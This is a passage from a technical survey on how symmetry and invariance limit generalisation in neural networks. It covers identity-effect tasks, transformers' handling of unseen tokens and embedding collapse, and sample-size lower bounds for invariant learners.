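No network of this kind can be perfect on real-valued vectors. Its output is continuous, so if it confidently classifies (x, x) as equal, it must also classify (x, x′) as equal for every x′ close enough to x. Geiger and colleagues prove this for their own networks, but the argument applies to any continuous function. This limit is harmless when the letters of an alphabet are well separated, but it becomes a problem when two letters are nearly blank, because their vectors are then close together.

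Geiger and colleagues also trained an LSTM to produce ABA patterns, with no examples of wrong patterns. An ordinary language model chooses its next output from a fixed vocabulary, and training would not teach it to choose an unseen item. They therefore had the network output a vector, and took the item with the nearest vector as its answer. The network trained on all 380 ABA sequences that 20 items allow. Given a new item A, it had to produce any other item and then A again. It succeeded, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, counting repetitions. The network did best with vectors of two entries, so each new item was a point in the same plane as the 20 training items.

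A harder task presented two pairs of items, and the correct answer was "yes" if both pairs matched or neither did. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000. Geiger and colleagues then took a network that had already learned simple equality and used it three times, once for each pair and once to compare the two results. This arrangement beat chance with no training on the new task and became almost perfect within 2,000 examples. The three copies share weights across levels of a problem instead of across positions in a word. However, the researchers connected the copies by hand, so the network did not discover that the task had this structure.

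The second experiment in *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* also suggests that structure helps. Each input was a graph of two rings of nodes joined by an edge, and the network had to judge whether the rings had the same length. The nodes had no labels, so there were no unseen symbols. The networks trained on rings of 3 to 8 nodes, with one length left out. A network that subtracted the states of the two joined nodes was perfect on the missing length, while one that added up the states of all the nodes did well but not perfectly. After training on all lengths up to 8, the subtracting network also handled rings of 9. When the test included rings of 10 or 11, it made mistakes on graphs where both rings were longer than any in training.

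### Variables, overlap and the evidence from people

These results bear on a dispute that began in the 1990s. Marcus argued that a learner can extend a rule such as "a word is good if it has the form xx" to new items only if it has variables, placeholders like x that can stand for any item. Marcus and colleagues took their 1999 experiment with infants as evidence for this, because the infants picked up within minutes a kind of pattern that a recurrent network failed to distinguish. McClelland and Plaut replied the same year that, in Brugiapaglia and colleagues' summary, networks can generalise to new inputs whose representations overlap with those in the training data.

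For a feedforward network with separate weights for each position, the theorem and the letter experiments support McClelland and Plaut's emphasis on overlap. Brugiapaglia and colleagues leave readers to decide whether the partial success with overlapping letters is an exception to Marcus's claim. It seems to be at least a weak exception, since the network has no variables in any ordinary sense.

Weight sharing fits neither side neatly. A network that uses one matrix for both letters treats each letter the same way wherever it occurs, which is part of what a variable does. But the LSTMs had this property and still failed, so it is not enough. Comparison units come closer to what Marcus had in mind, because they apply one fixed operation to whatever the two inputs contain. Even with these units, the prediction for YZ under one-hot encoding depends on chance unless the network also shares the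 weights that combine the units' outputs. Transformers, which also use one table of vectors for all positions, raise the same issue in a different form.

People and animals can recognise repetition in new material, though not always easily. In experiments the linguist Gillian Gallagher published in 2013, adults learned a distinction between identical and non-identical consonants more readily than an arbitrary one, and extended it to new pairs. Berent's work on Hebrew, from 2002 onwards, also supports this, subject to the disagreement about how speakers encode the sound *th*. Geiger and colleagues review a wider range of results. Newborns are sensitive to repetition, and bees learn to tell "same" from "different" in relatively few trials. But preschool children struggle to match a pair AA with a new pair BB, and the apes that succeed have had language experience or special training. Pigeons,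 crows and baboons can learn such relations imperfectly, sometimes after thousands of trials, and do better when the training items are more varied.

Geiger and colleagues use this evidence to argue that success does not prove the mind contains symbols. If it did, bees would have symbols too, and the theory would not explain why some tasks are so much harder than others. The objection is fair, but it does not show that people lack symbols, and the networks that Geiger and colleagues trained needed far more examples than infants get in a few minutes.

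The theorem cannot settle how people do it, because both premises are doubtful for them. Readers of the puzzle have long experience with Y and Z, which raises the same difficulty as a network's pretraining. Infants, too, have heard months of speech before they enter a laboratory.

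## Transformers and symbols never seen in training

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, share weights across positions, as recurrent networks do. They also have two features that matter for unseen symbols. They compare tokens directly with one another, and they often have to answer with a token instead of a rating.

A transformer stores one trained vector per token in an *embedding table* and uses it wherever the token occurs, adding separate information about position. *Attention* heads then let each position collect information from others. A head scores a pair of positions by the inner product of their transformed vectors, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. Feedforward layers process the result. The output layer also has one vector per token, and it scores each possible next token by the inner product of that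 token's vector with the network's final state. A *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities. Many models use the same table for input and output.

### Renaming every token at once

Exchanging the vectors of Y and Z in both tables makes the network treat Y as it used to treat Z, and vice versa. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) states as a general lemma that, for any renaming of the vocabulary, a model with renamed tables gives the renamed text the same probability that the original model gave the original text. The other weights stay the same because the other layers receive only vectors.

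The lemma assumes fixed weights, but it extends to training. The induction over training steps works as it did for the matrix C, because the usual random initialisations and optimisers treat all tokens alike. A transformer trained from scratch is therefore an invariant learner, in distribution, under any renaming of tokens applied to the whole text.

As in recurrent networks, this symmetry does not force the learner to give YY and YZ the same rating. Three-token strings of unseen tokens fall into five orbits, one for each pattern of equal and unequal tokens: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. The learner can rate each pattern separately, which is enough for a rule about repetition.

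The theorem also allows a transformer to copy a token that it never saw in training. Let P(D, c, t) be the probability that a model trained on D gives to token t after the context c. If τ(D) = D, then

P(D, τ(c), τ(t)) = P(τ(D), τ(c), τ(t)) = P(D, c, t)

Suppose that τ swaps Y and Z, and the task is to repeat the only token in the context. The equation then implies that the model repeats Y exactly as reliably as Z, which is also true of a perfect copier. It forces the model to give Y and Z equal probability as outputs only when the context contains neither. With random initialization, these equalities hold in distribution. If transformers fail to copy unseen tokens, the cause must be something other than this symmetry.

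### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* studies these problems as *template tasks*. A template is a string with placeholders, and each training example fills them with tokens, using different tokens for different placeholders. The puzzle about doubled words has the templates αα, with label 1, and αβ, with label −1. In another task, the templates are small programs that set α = 1 and β = −1 and then print one of the two, and the label is the printed number. The test programs use variable names that never occur in training.

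The main theorem covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the output layer trains, so that it becomes a kernel method. For n training examples and any string that fits one of the templates, the error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). The constants C and c depend on the task. The number ρ measures how varied the names are. If a template has w placeholders and training fills them evenly from m names, each name occurs in a share w/m of that template's examples, and ρ is the inverse of the largest such share. For the doubled-word task, ρ = m/2. Quadrupling the number of names halves the second term.

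The proof works because the transformer's kernel depends on which positions within a single input hold the same token. YY and AA contain different letters, but in each the two positions match. The kernel of a fully connected network lacks this information.

The theorem does not show that learning is quick. In experiments, fully trained transformers needed a large number of examples for such simple tasks before they performed well on new names. The experimenters also picked the best of 1,000 epochs by testing on another set of unseen names, so the results do not show whether the ability lasts until the end of training.

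Adding one parameter to each attention head reduced the data needed on several tasks by about a factor of ten. A head ordinarily gives two tokens with vectors u and v the score uᵀWv. Replacing W with W + aI, where a is the new parameter and I is the identity matrix, adds a·uᵀv to the score. The inner product uᵀv is large when the tokens are the same and close to 0 for two random vectors in many dimensions. Training on any token adjusts a, and the adjustment carries over to tokens never seen in training.

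### Why copying is harder than classifying

The same paper proves that a transformer with a very large embedding dimension fails to learn to repeat an unseen token. With a single input token, attention has nothing to choose between, so the score for answering t to the input s has the form eₜᵀMeₛ, where e is a token's vector and M combines the trained matrices. At the start, gradient descent adds to M roughly a multiple of

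e₁e₁ᵀ + … + eₙeₙᵀ

summed over the n training tokens. If the vectors are random, with length 1 and d entries, this sum contributes a little over 1 to the score for repeating a training token, but only about n/d for an unseen one. With 100 training tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the two contributions are 1.1 and 0.1. The second vanishes as d grows. This is again a matter of how much of a new vector lies in the span of the old ones.

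The proof covers only the first instant of training, but in experiments copying also got worse as the embedding dimension grew. The proposed fix adds a second parameter, b, and replaces M with M + bI. This adds about b to the score for repeating any token, and training on familiar tokens is enough to increase b.

Both parameters also help slightly with ordinary text. Adding them to every head of GPT-2 added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next token, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Some heads of the pretrained GPT-2 already have matrices with a strong diagonal, as if training had produced something like aI by itself.

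### Accidental overlaps between training words

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, study training with a limited supply of token names. They consider any kernel whose value stays the same when one renames the tokens of both inputs in the same way. If two strings have no tokens in common, its value then depends only on their templates. If no two training strings shared a token, the problem would reduce to one with a single input per template. A learner that separates the templates in this smaller problem classifies every string of unseen tokens correctly.

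Real training strings do share tokens, and each overlap, or *collision*, can move the kernel away from this ideal. In the doubled-word task with m letters, two independently drawn doubled words share a letter with probability 1/m. A doubled word shares a letter with a mismatched word with probability 2/m. For two mismatched words the probability is

(4m − 6) / (m(m − 1))

These probabilities form a two-by-two matrix.

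| Pair of templates | General formula | 24 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| αα and αα | 1/m | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| αα and αβ | 2/m | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| αβ and αβ | (4m − 6)/(m(m − 1)) | 16.3% | 0.4% |

Mismatched words collide about four times as often as doubled ones, a difference that the single number ρ = m/2 does not capture. ρ also does not indicate whether the effects of different collisions add up or cancel.

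A small kernel shows the cancellation. Let s be 1 for a doubled word and −1 for any other, and let the similarity of two words be the sum of 1, the product of their values of s, and the number of positions where their letters match. Renaming letters does not change this kernel. The table gives the ratings of YY and YZ after an exact fit to each of three small data sets, where 1 means "good" and −1 means "bad".

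| Training words | Pairs with a letter in the same position | YY | YZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, BB, AB | 2 | 0.91 | −0.73 |
| AA, BB, AB, BA | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| The eight words of the puzzle | 8 | 1 | −1 |

The second data set has twice as many collisions as the first, but their effects cancel exactly. In the puzzle, they cancel because each letter occurs in each position once in a good word and once in a bad one. The kernel includes a comparison, through s, so the eight words are enough to rate both unseen words perfectly.

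Guan and Bradic give a similar example with the templates αβα and αββ, filling (α, β) in both with the pairs ab, ac, db and dc. Of the 16 ways to match a positive example with a negative one, 12 involve a shared name. If a shared first name raises the kernel value by one unit and a shared second name lowers it by one, the two changes cancel in the four matches that share both names. The other eight matches share only one name, and their changes cancel within each row and column of the 4 × 4 table of matches.

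The main theorem uses the whole pattern of overlaps to limit how far collisions can move the rating of a new string. If the rating moves by less than the ideal learner's margin of safety, the trained learner classifies the string correctly. Adding variable names does not remove every overlap, because words that belong to the template itself, such as "print" in a program, occur in all its examples. The theory assumes that only the output layer trains, so it leaves out any change in how the network represents tokens.

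### Output vectors that become alike

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that the output vectors of unseen tokens collapse towards nearly the same vector during training. In the earlier letter experiments, the data never changed the input weights of unseen letters. Training does change the output vectors of unseen tokens, because every step lowers the scores of all wrong answers, including tokens that never occur.

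Let Wᵢ and Wⱼ be the output vectors of two unseen tokens and Δ = Wⱼ − Wᵢ the gap between them. On each training example, the network has a final state φ of length at most r and gives the two tokens probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ. A gradient step of size η with a squared penalty of strength λ changes the gap to

Δ′ = (1 − λη)Δ − η × average of (pⱼ − pᵢ)φ

The two probabilities differ only because the two scores do. By the mean value theorem, pⱼ − pᵢ = q(φᵀΔ) for some q between pᵢ and pⱼ. If p is the largest probability that the model gives either token on any example, each term in the average has length at most r²p‖Δ‖. Hence

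‖Δ′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p)‖Δ‖

The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when r²p < λ. As the model fits its data, p approaches 0, so the condition eventually holds.

This condition is stricter than it needs to be. Putting the expression for pⱼ − pᵢ back into the first equation gives

Δ′ = (1 − λη)Δ − η × average of q φφᵀΔ

The second term removes part of the gap along each φ, so for small enough steps it never widens the gap. The gap then shrinks by at least the factor 1 − λη for any p, and it can shrink even without a penalty. Lazić and colleagues found that the vectors of unseen tokens were much more alike than those of seen tokens even at λ = 0, which the original condition cannot explain. The argument here fits that result, although they trained with AdamW, which the proof does not cover.

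The penalty's direct effect was probably small in the main experiments. With λ = 0.001 and a peak step size of 0.0001, multiplying by 1 − λη at each step closes only about 0.5% of the gap in 50,000 steps. The main cause of the collapse is more likely that each example moves the vectors of all unseen tokens away from φ by nearly the same amount, and Adam magnifies such small, steady gradients. This gives the vectors a large common part, which raises their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) even if the gaps between them stay the same size. Larger penalties did make the collapse worse, so they also contribute.

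When input and output share one embedding table, the collapse also affects how the network reads unseen tokens. If Y and Z had exactly the same vector, YY and YZ would be the same input. The renaming symmetry allows a transformer to distinguish them, but training can remove the information it needs.

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of word learning in transformers, traced a similar collapse to the embedding table. Nouns absent from training produced almost identical internal states, with a cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Replacing the new nouns' embeddings with those of trained nouns lowered the similarity to 0.735, so the later layers were not the cause.

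### Logic problems with unseen names

Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences on logic problems. Each problem has some facts, rules such as "if A then B", and a question about whether another statement follows. A ten-layer transformer learned to write out its reasoning before answering, so it had to copy names as well as compare them. Training used 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 names and left out another 100 tokens. Some test problems used only familiar names, some had one unseen name in the question, and some used unseen names throughout.

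All versions did well with familiar names. The standard transformer failed when even one name was unseen, usually because it left the name out of its reasoning or wrote a familiar one instead. Lazić and colleagues therefore added *copy attention*, extra heads that pass the original input vectors straight to the output layer. They also tried keeping the table fixed at its random starting values, or replacing those values with new random ones every 100 steps.

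| Embedding table | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with one or more unseen names | Handles one unseen name if training used 9,600 names; fails when all are unseen |
| Fixed at random values | Generalises | Generalises, with higher accuracy |
| Reset throughout training | Generalises if training used enough names | Generalises |
| Reset for the first 10,000 steps only | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises unless training used only 150 names |

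The first row shows that copy attention lets the network produce a new name but cannot help it tell several new names apart. But the collapse does not always cause failure. In the last row, the vectors of unseen tokens became similar again after the resets stopped, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the network with copy attention still distinguished the tokens.

With copy attention and a normally trained table, networks trained on 600 or 2,400 names could also copy a single unseen name early in training, but they later lost this ability, so a test at the end of training would not have detected it.

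A general language model needs to store information about words, so neither a fixed table nor a constantly reset one suits it. On ordinary web text, fixing the table made predictions considerably worse, while copy attention improved them slightly. Resetting only the names' vectors worked less well than resetting the whole table, and Lazić and colleagues have no explanation for this.

Tokens absent from the training data rarely appear in a language model's input, because the tokenizer splits an unfamiliar name into several familiar tokens. This avoids the collapse but causes other errors. In a small follow-up, networks trained on names of up to two or three tokens tended to cut longer names short. Networks trained on longer names sometimes confused two names that began the same way.

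### The unused tokens of Gemma 3

Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, including 99 that the developers left unused for others to assign a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared the vectors of these unused tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table shows the average cosine similarity between two tokens of the same kind, in the versions trained to follow instructions.

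| Model size | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The collapse is therefore partial, and much weaker in the larger models, which also have longer vectors.

They then trained the smallest model further on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in roughly 500 steps when the names were English adjectives or letters, and in about 5,000 when they were the unused tokens. The collapse may explain the delay, but adjectives and letters also have the advantage of trained vectors that the rest of the model can already use. Giving the unused tokens new random vectors before training would separate the two explanations.

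### Forgetting on purpose

Resetting the table during training is called *active forgetting*. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) used it in *Dual Process Learning* to preserve what they call structural in-context learning, the ability to process a token using only its context when its vector is random.

They first looked for this ability in saved stages of three training runs of the language model BERT. In sentences of the form "The dog is happy", they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, then checked whether a simple classifier could still distinguish the noun from the adjective using the model's internal states. Accuracy rose early in training and fell back to chance by the end.

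They found the same rise and fall in a small transformer trained on an artificial language with 10,000 words. The transformer had to identify a word as a noun or an adjective and then repeat words in a pattern that depended on the answer. Resetting the table every 1,000 steps gave almost perfect accuracy on unseen words. Since no word keeps its vector for long, memorising vectors stops helping, and the network has to use the context. Some words had to be ambiguous, because the network never learned to use the context if every word was always a noun or always an adjective.

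Lazić and colleagues argue that the collapse they describe explains why resetting helps. Collapse cannot be the whole explanation, because Anand and colleagues tested with new random vectors, which do not collapse. In those tests, the rest of the network must have learned to rely on features that only trained vectors have. Resetting also prevents this, because the network keeps receiving untrained vectors during training.

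Permanent resets stop the model from storing facts about words, so Anand and colleagues also tried resetting only during an initial period. After that period, the network memorised common words and still used the context for rare and unseen ones. The same schedule failed for the standard transformer on the logic problems. Lazić and colleagues say the earlier work included no tasks that require copying, but the artificial language does require copying, so it is unclear why the results differ.

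A milder version works on a model that is already trained. Anand and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, each time replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors and then restoring the original table. This greatly improved its accuracy on simple syllogisms about a random token, while ordinary further training did not. Performance with familiar words stayed about the same.

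### Building the symmetry in

A designer can also make the trained model itself respect renaming, so the result holds in every run. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) does this by processing the input once for each variable name in it. In the copy for the name x, every x has one special vector, and all other names share a placeholder vector. The model processes every copy with the same weights and shares information between copies by averaging. Renaming the variables only reorders the copies, so the answer changes in exactly the corresponding way. The model needs no separate vector for a new name, so there is none that could collapse.

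The benefit was clearest when the training data broke the symmetry. In one experiment on logical formulas, the variable names always appeared in the same order in the training answers. A standard transformer trained on these data solved 42% of ordinary test problems, and the symmetric one solved 98%. After training on formulas with at most five variables, the symmetric model correctly solved about 95% of a test set with up to ten variables and longer formulas.

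A model can be accurate without answering consistently when variables are renamed, because a formula usually has several correct solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of a sample of these problems. But when Işık and Li renamed the variables in five-variable problems, almost every renaming led to a different answer, even after they translated the names back.

The method requires a lot of computing power when there are many variables, since each one needs its own copy of the computation. Işık and Li tested it with up to ten, but a program may contain hundreds. The method also cannot output a variable name that isn't in the input, because it creates copies only for names that are.

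### When symmetric data keep the weights simple

Symmetry in the data can have a similar effect on an ordinary transformer, provided that its weights are initialized suitably. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, an attention matrix that assigns a score to every pair of tokens has a million entries. If renaming the tokens must leave the matrix unchanged, all pairs of equal tokens have one score and all pairs of different tokens have another, so two numbers determine the whole matrix. Adding the same amount to both numbers doesn't change the softmax output, so only the difference between them matters. This difference is the extra score for a match, which the parameter a adjusts directly.

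Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, prove a result of this kind for a broad class of tasks. In a typical task, the model reads pairs such as "ab" and "gh", then a second "a", and must answer "b". If the data are symmetric under renaming the symbols and shifting the pairs' positions, the average gradient at symmetric weights is symmetric too. Weights that start symmetric therefore stay symmetric throughout training. For a network with two attention layers of one head each, the set of symmetric weights has only 28 dimensions. Four of them account for most of what the network learns. Three together let the network find the earlier "a" and copy the token after it, and the fourth lets it recall a memorised partner for "a".

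The two solutions compete, which may help to explain why the ability to handle new tokens can be hard to learn. The memorised solution develops first and removes most of the error on common tokens. Let f be the share of questions about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and g the share of common tokens with an unusual partner in the text. Once memorisation is complete, and if the vocabulary is large, Musat and colleagues prove that the copying solution receives only a fraction

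f + (1 − f)g

of its original gradient. With f = g = 0.1, this is 19%.

The proofs assume that the token vectors are fixed and perpendicular, and that rare tokens get new random vectors in every sequence, much as in active forgetting. They also use the gradient averaged over all possible data, whereas real training uses random batches. Ordinary random initial weights lie outside the symmetric set. In experiments the weights moved towards this set during training, but Musat and colleagues have not proved that this always happens.

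## How many examples an invariant learner needs

The tie between YY and YZ involves only two words, but a learner can have many such ties at once, and each lasts until a training example breaks it. Counting the ties gives a lower bound on *sample size*, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

### One sign for every coordinate

Li and colleagues start with a simple task in d dimensions. Each input has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1, and the correct label is the sign of that entry. With d = 3, for example, (0, 1, 0) is positive and (0, 0, −1) is negative. All 2d inputs are equally likely.

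Suppose no training example uses coordinate i, and let τ reverse the sign of that coordinate. Every training input has a 0 there, so τ(D) = D. If the learner is invariant under sign flips, its ratings of the two inputs that use coordinate i have the same distribution. As with YY and YZ, it therefore gets one of the two wrong on average.

A training set of n examples uses at most n coordinates. If n is at most d/2, at least half the coordinates are unseen, and the overall error is at least 1/4. Random examples often repeat a coordinate, so the true position is worse. A given coordinate is still unseen after n draws with probability (1 − 1/d)ⁿ, and the expected error is therefore at least

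½(1 − 1/d)ⁿ

With 100 coordinates, this is 30% after 50 examples and 18% after 100. The learner needs at least 230 examples to bring it below 5%.

Li and colleagues derive the figure of 1/4 differently. A rotation-invariant learner's rating depends on the test input only through its inner products with the training inputs, and these are all 0 for an unseen coordinate. The sign-flip argument assumes less. Because a sign flip is a signed permutation, the bound also covers Adam, as long as the distribution of starting weights is symmetric around zero.

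A model that scores x as a(x₁ + … + x_d), with one trained weight a, can learn the task from a single example because the label is the sum of the entries. All coordinates share this weight, so changing it cannot undo a sign flip in just one of them.

### Two white pixels

The same counting works for permutations. Li and colleagues consider a ring of d pixels, all black except for two white ones. The white pixels are either next to each other or have one black pixel between them, and the learner must tell the two kinds of picture apart.

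Pair the picture whose white pixels are i and i + 1 with the one whose white pixels are i and i + 2. Swapping pixels i + 1 and i + 2 turns one picture into the other. If both of those pixels are black in every training picture, the swap leaves the data unchanged, and a permutation-invariant learner must treat the two pictures alike. Each training picture has two white pixels, and each white pixel can break at most two of the d ties. So n examples break at most 4n ties. With d/8 examples, half the pairs are still tied and the error is at least 1/4. (The published theorem has d/10.)

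With 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network trained by Adam therefore needs more than 125 examples to get its error below a quarter. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so it needs only one picture of each kind in training. Li and colleagues prove that log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples are enough for perfect accuracy with probability 1 − δ, if training finds a network that fits them. For 99% confidence, nine examples are enough, regardless of the number of pixels.

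### When no map leaves the data unchanged

The inputs in both tasks are mostly zeros, which makes it easy to find a map other than the identity that leaves them fixed. Once there are d inputs with random real entries, however, they normally span the whole space, and the identity is the only linear map that fixes them all. Rating impossibility doesn't apply to such data, but the learner's invariance still increases the number of examples it needs.

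The argument goes back to 2004 and Ng, in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Let h be the rule to be learned, and let h∘τ be the rule that gives x the rating h(τ(x)). Suppose we train an invariant learner on inputs x₁, …, xₙ rated by h∘τ, and then test it on w. Premise 2 lets us apply τ to all the inputs without changing the result:

L({(xᵢ, h(τ(xᵢ)))}, w) = L({(τ(xᵢ), h(τ(xᵢ)))}, τ(w))

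On the right, the learner trains on the inputs τ(xᵢ) with ratings h(τ(xᵢ)). If τ does not change the distribution of inputs, these examples are another random sample for learning h, so the learner's average error is the same on h∘τ as on h.

So an invariant learner that learns h from n examples also learns every transformed version of h from n examples. Together, those versions form the *enlarged class*, so n is at least the number of examples that the best learner, invariant or not, would need if the target could be any member of this class. Li and colleagues show that this bound is exact for groups such as the permutations or the rotations. Applying one randomly chosen map to all the inputs of the best learner for the enlarged class, before training and testing, produces an invariant learner that does just as well.

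In the sign task, the enlarged class under sign flips has 2^d rules, one for each assignment of signs to the d coordinates. An invariant learner has to learn each of the d signs separately, although they are all the same in the actual task.

A 1991 counting argument by Benedek and Itai derives the number of examples a learner needs from the size of a class of rules. Suppose the class contains N rules, any two of which disagree on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs. A model with error at most ε can be within ε of only one rule, so it identifies the true one. Since n yes-or-no labels have only 2ⁿ possible combinations, the learner needs roughly log₂ N examples to distinguish all N rules.

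### Fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks

Li and colleagues apply this to inputs with 2d independent normal entries. The label says whether the squares of the first d entries add up to more than the squares of the last d. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent from a normally distributed start is invariant under all orthogonal maps, and these maps turn the rule into a very large class. Writing u and v for the two halves of the input, the class includes the sign of

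uᵀQv

for every d × d orthogonal matrix Q. Choosing Q means choosing d(d − 1)/2 independent numbers, so the number of clearly different rules is exponential in d². Its logarithm, and hence the number of examples, is of order d². A suitable convolutional network has only a weight for each half and a constant to find, so the number it needs does not depend on d.

A regression version of the result has explicit constants. The target can be any weighted sum of the d squared entries, and the learner sees its numerical value. To reduce the squared error to a share ε of what it would get by always answering 0, a rotation-invariant learner needs at least

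(1 − ε) d(d + 3)/2 − 1

examples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1 this is 4,634, while a convolutional network needs at most 100.

The task with the two halves is hard for every rotation-invariant learner on the same distribution of inputs. Ng's argument proves something weaker, because it finds a hard distribution separately for each learner, and changing the learning-rate schedule might make that distribution easy. Normally distributed inputs avoid this problem because rotating them does not change their distribution. Real images have no such symmetry, so Li and colleagues also tested networks on identifying which of two colour channels in a picture had the larger norm. Convolutional networks beat fully connected ones on both random inputs and CIFAR-10 photographs.

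In a convolutional network, unlike a fully connected one, each unit receives only a small patch of the input, and all patches share the same weights. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, separate the two effects by also testing a locally connected network, which has patches but no weight sharing. The inputs have 4d normally distributed entries, which the networks process in neighbouring pairs (x₁, x₂). The target is the product of two sums, each adding x₁² − x₂² over a different half of the pairs.

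If every pair has its own weights, the network can compensate for swapping the two entries of any one pair by swapping the two corresponding weights. Each swap reverses the sign of one term in the target, so a locally connected network must learn roughly 2d signs one by one, as in the sign task. A network with shared weights cannot compensate for a swap in a single pair, so this requirement does not apply to it.

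| Network | Maps that leave training unchanged | Examples needed, up to smaller factors |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, gradient descent | All orthogonal maps | d² |
| Locally connected, gradient descent or Adam | Swaps within any pair | d |
| Convolutional | No swap within a single pair | log² d |

On this task, using patches and sharing weights each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about d, but the comparison in the table has caveats. The lower bounds are proportional to the variance of the label noise, so they are zero if the labels are exact. The upper bounds describe the network with the smallest penalised error, and Wang and Wu do not prove that gradient descent finds it. The d² bound also does not cover Adam, but a fully connected network trained by Adam is still invariant under swaps within pairs, so the bound of order d should apply to it.

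### Irrelevant features and noisy labels

Ng studied learning from data with many irrelevant features. Logistic regression with an absolute-value penalty needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For rotation-invariant learners, such as logistic regression with a squared penalty, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of features, d.

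The enlarged classes explain the difference. Suppose the label is the sign of the first of d features. An absolute-value penalty leaves the learner invariant under signed permutations, which can turn this rule into the sign of any feature or its opposite, giving 2d rules. Telling them apart takes at least log₂(2d) labels, which is 11 for 1,024 features and 21 for about a million. Rotations can turn the same rule into the sign of the input's component along any direction, and a direction in d dimensions has d − 1 degrees of freedom.

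Earlier bounds of this kind became trivial once there were d examples. If the label is exactly the value of one feature, d independent examples determine all the weights of a linear model, and a rotation-invariant method such as least squares finds them. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* that d examples are no longer enough when the labels are slightly noisy.

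Their inputs are the d rows of a random orthogonal matrix, scaled so that a typical entry has size 1. Each row occurs m times, which gives md examples. The label is the first entry plus independent noise of variance σ². They prove that every rotation-invariant learner has an expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of at least

((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m)

A learner that always answers 0 has an error of 1 on this scale. With σ² = 1 and nine examples per feature, a rotation-invariant learner still has an error of about 0.1, however many features there are.

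A short calculation shows where this comes from. Least squares gives each of the d weights an error of variance σ²/(md), so the total is σ²/m. Shrinking all the weights by a common factor c changes the total to

(1 − c)² + c²σ²/m

Its minimum is σ²/(σ² + m), which is the bound except for the factor (d − 1)/d. Shrinking only the d − 1 useless weights would be better, but a rotation-invariant learner has no basis for doing so because it treats the direction of the first feature like any other.

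A small change to the model is enough to escape. Warmuth and colleagues replace each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and train u and v by gradient descent. The model can represent exactly the same functions as before. But if gᵢ is the gradient for wᵢ, the gradients for uᵢ and vᵢ are vᵢgᵢ and uᵢgᵢ, so a small step of size η changes the product by about

−η(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ

Weights that are already large change quickly and weights near zero hardly change, so the useful weight grows while the others are still close to zero. Training has to stop at that point, because the model eventually fits the noise and reaches the least-squares solution. With early stopping, the error is of order σ² log d/(md), about d/log d times smaller than the rotation-invariant bound.

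Not every way of breaking the rotation symmetry is enough. Adam and AdaGrad also break it, but Warmuth and colleagues found that both tend to fit the noise before the signal in this problem. Natural gradient descent, which is designed to give the same result regardless of how the parameters are written, gains nothing from the product form and is still subject to the bound.

The proof requires inputs with a rotationally symmetric distribution. Without that condition, a rotation-invariant learner with the usual correlations between pixels built in could in principle compare them with the correlations in rotated data, work out the rotation and undo it. Warmuth and colleagues tested whether ordinary training does anything similar, using the Fashion MNIST pictures of clothing. A standard network and one with products in its first layer both reached 85% accuracy. When the researchers doubled the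 number of pixels in each picture by adding random ones, the network with products stayed at 85% and the standard one fell to 71%.

### Gradient descent with noisy steps

More examples do not always help, because a learner may also need too many training steps. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) study gradient descent with access to the whole distribution of inputs but limited precision. At each step, the procedure clips the network's gradient on each input to length R, averages the clipped gradients over all inputs, updates the parameters with learning rate η, and adds normal noise of standard deviation s to every parameter.

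The difficulty of a target f for a learner invariant under a group G depends on a number called the *alignment*:

α = the largest possible average, over maps τ in G, of (E[f(τ(x))h(x)])²

Here E is the average over inputs x, and the maximum is over all functions h with E[h(x)²] = 1. The alignment is large if a single h correlates well with most transformed versions of f, and small if those versions differ too much for that.

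Suppose that the distribution of inputs is invariant under G. After T steps, the probability that the network's squared error is at least ε lower than that of always answering 0 is at most

(ηR/2s)√(Tα) + α/ε

The reason is again the enlarged class. The part of each gradient that depends on the target is a correlation between the target and some function computed by the network. If α is tiny, that correlation is tiny for most versions of the target, and the added noise hides it. The network then takes almost the same steps whichever version it is meant to learn.

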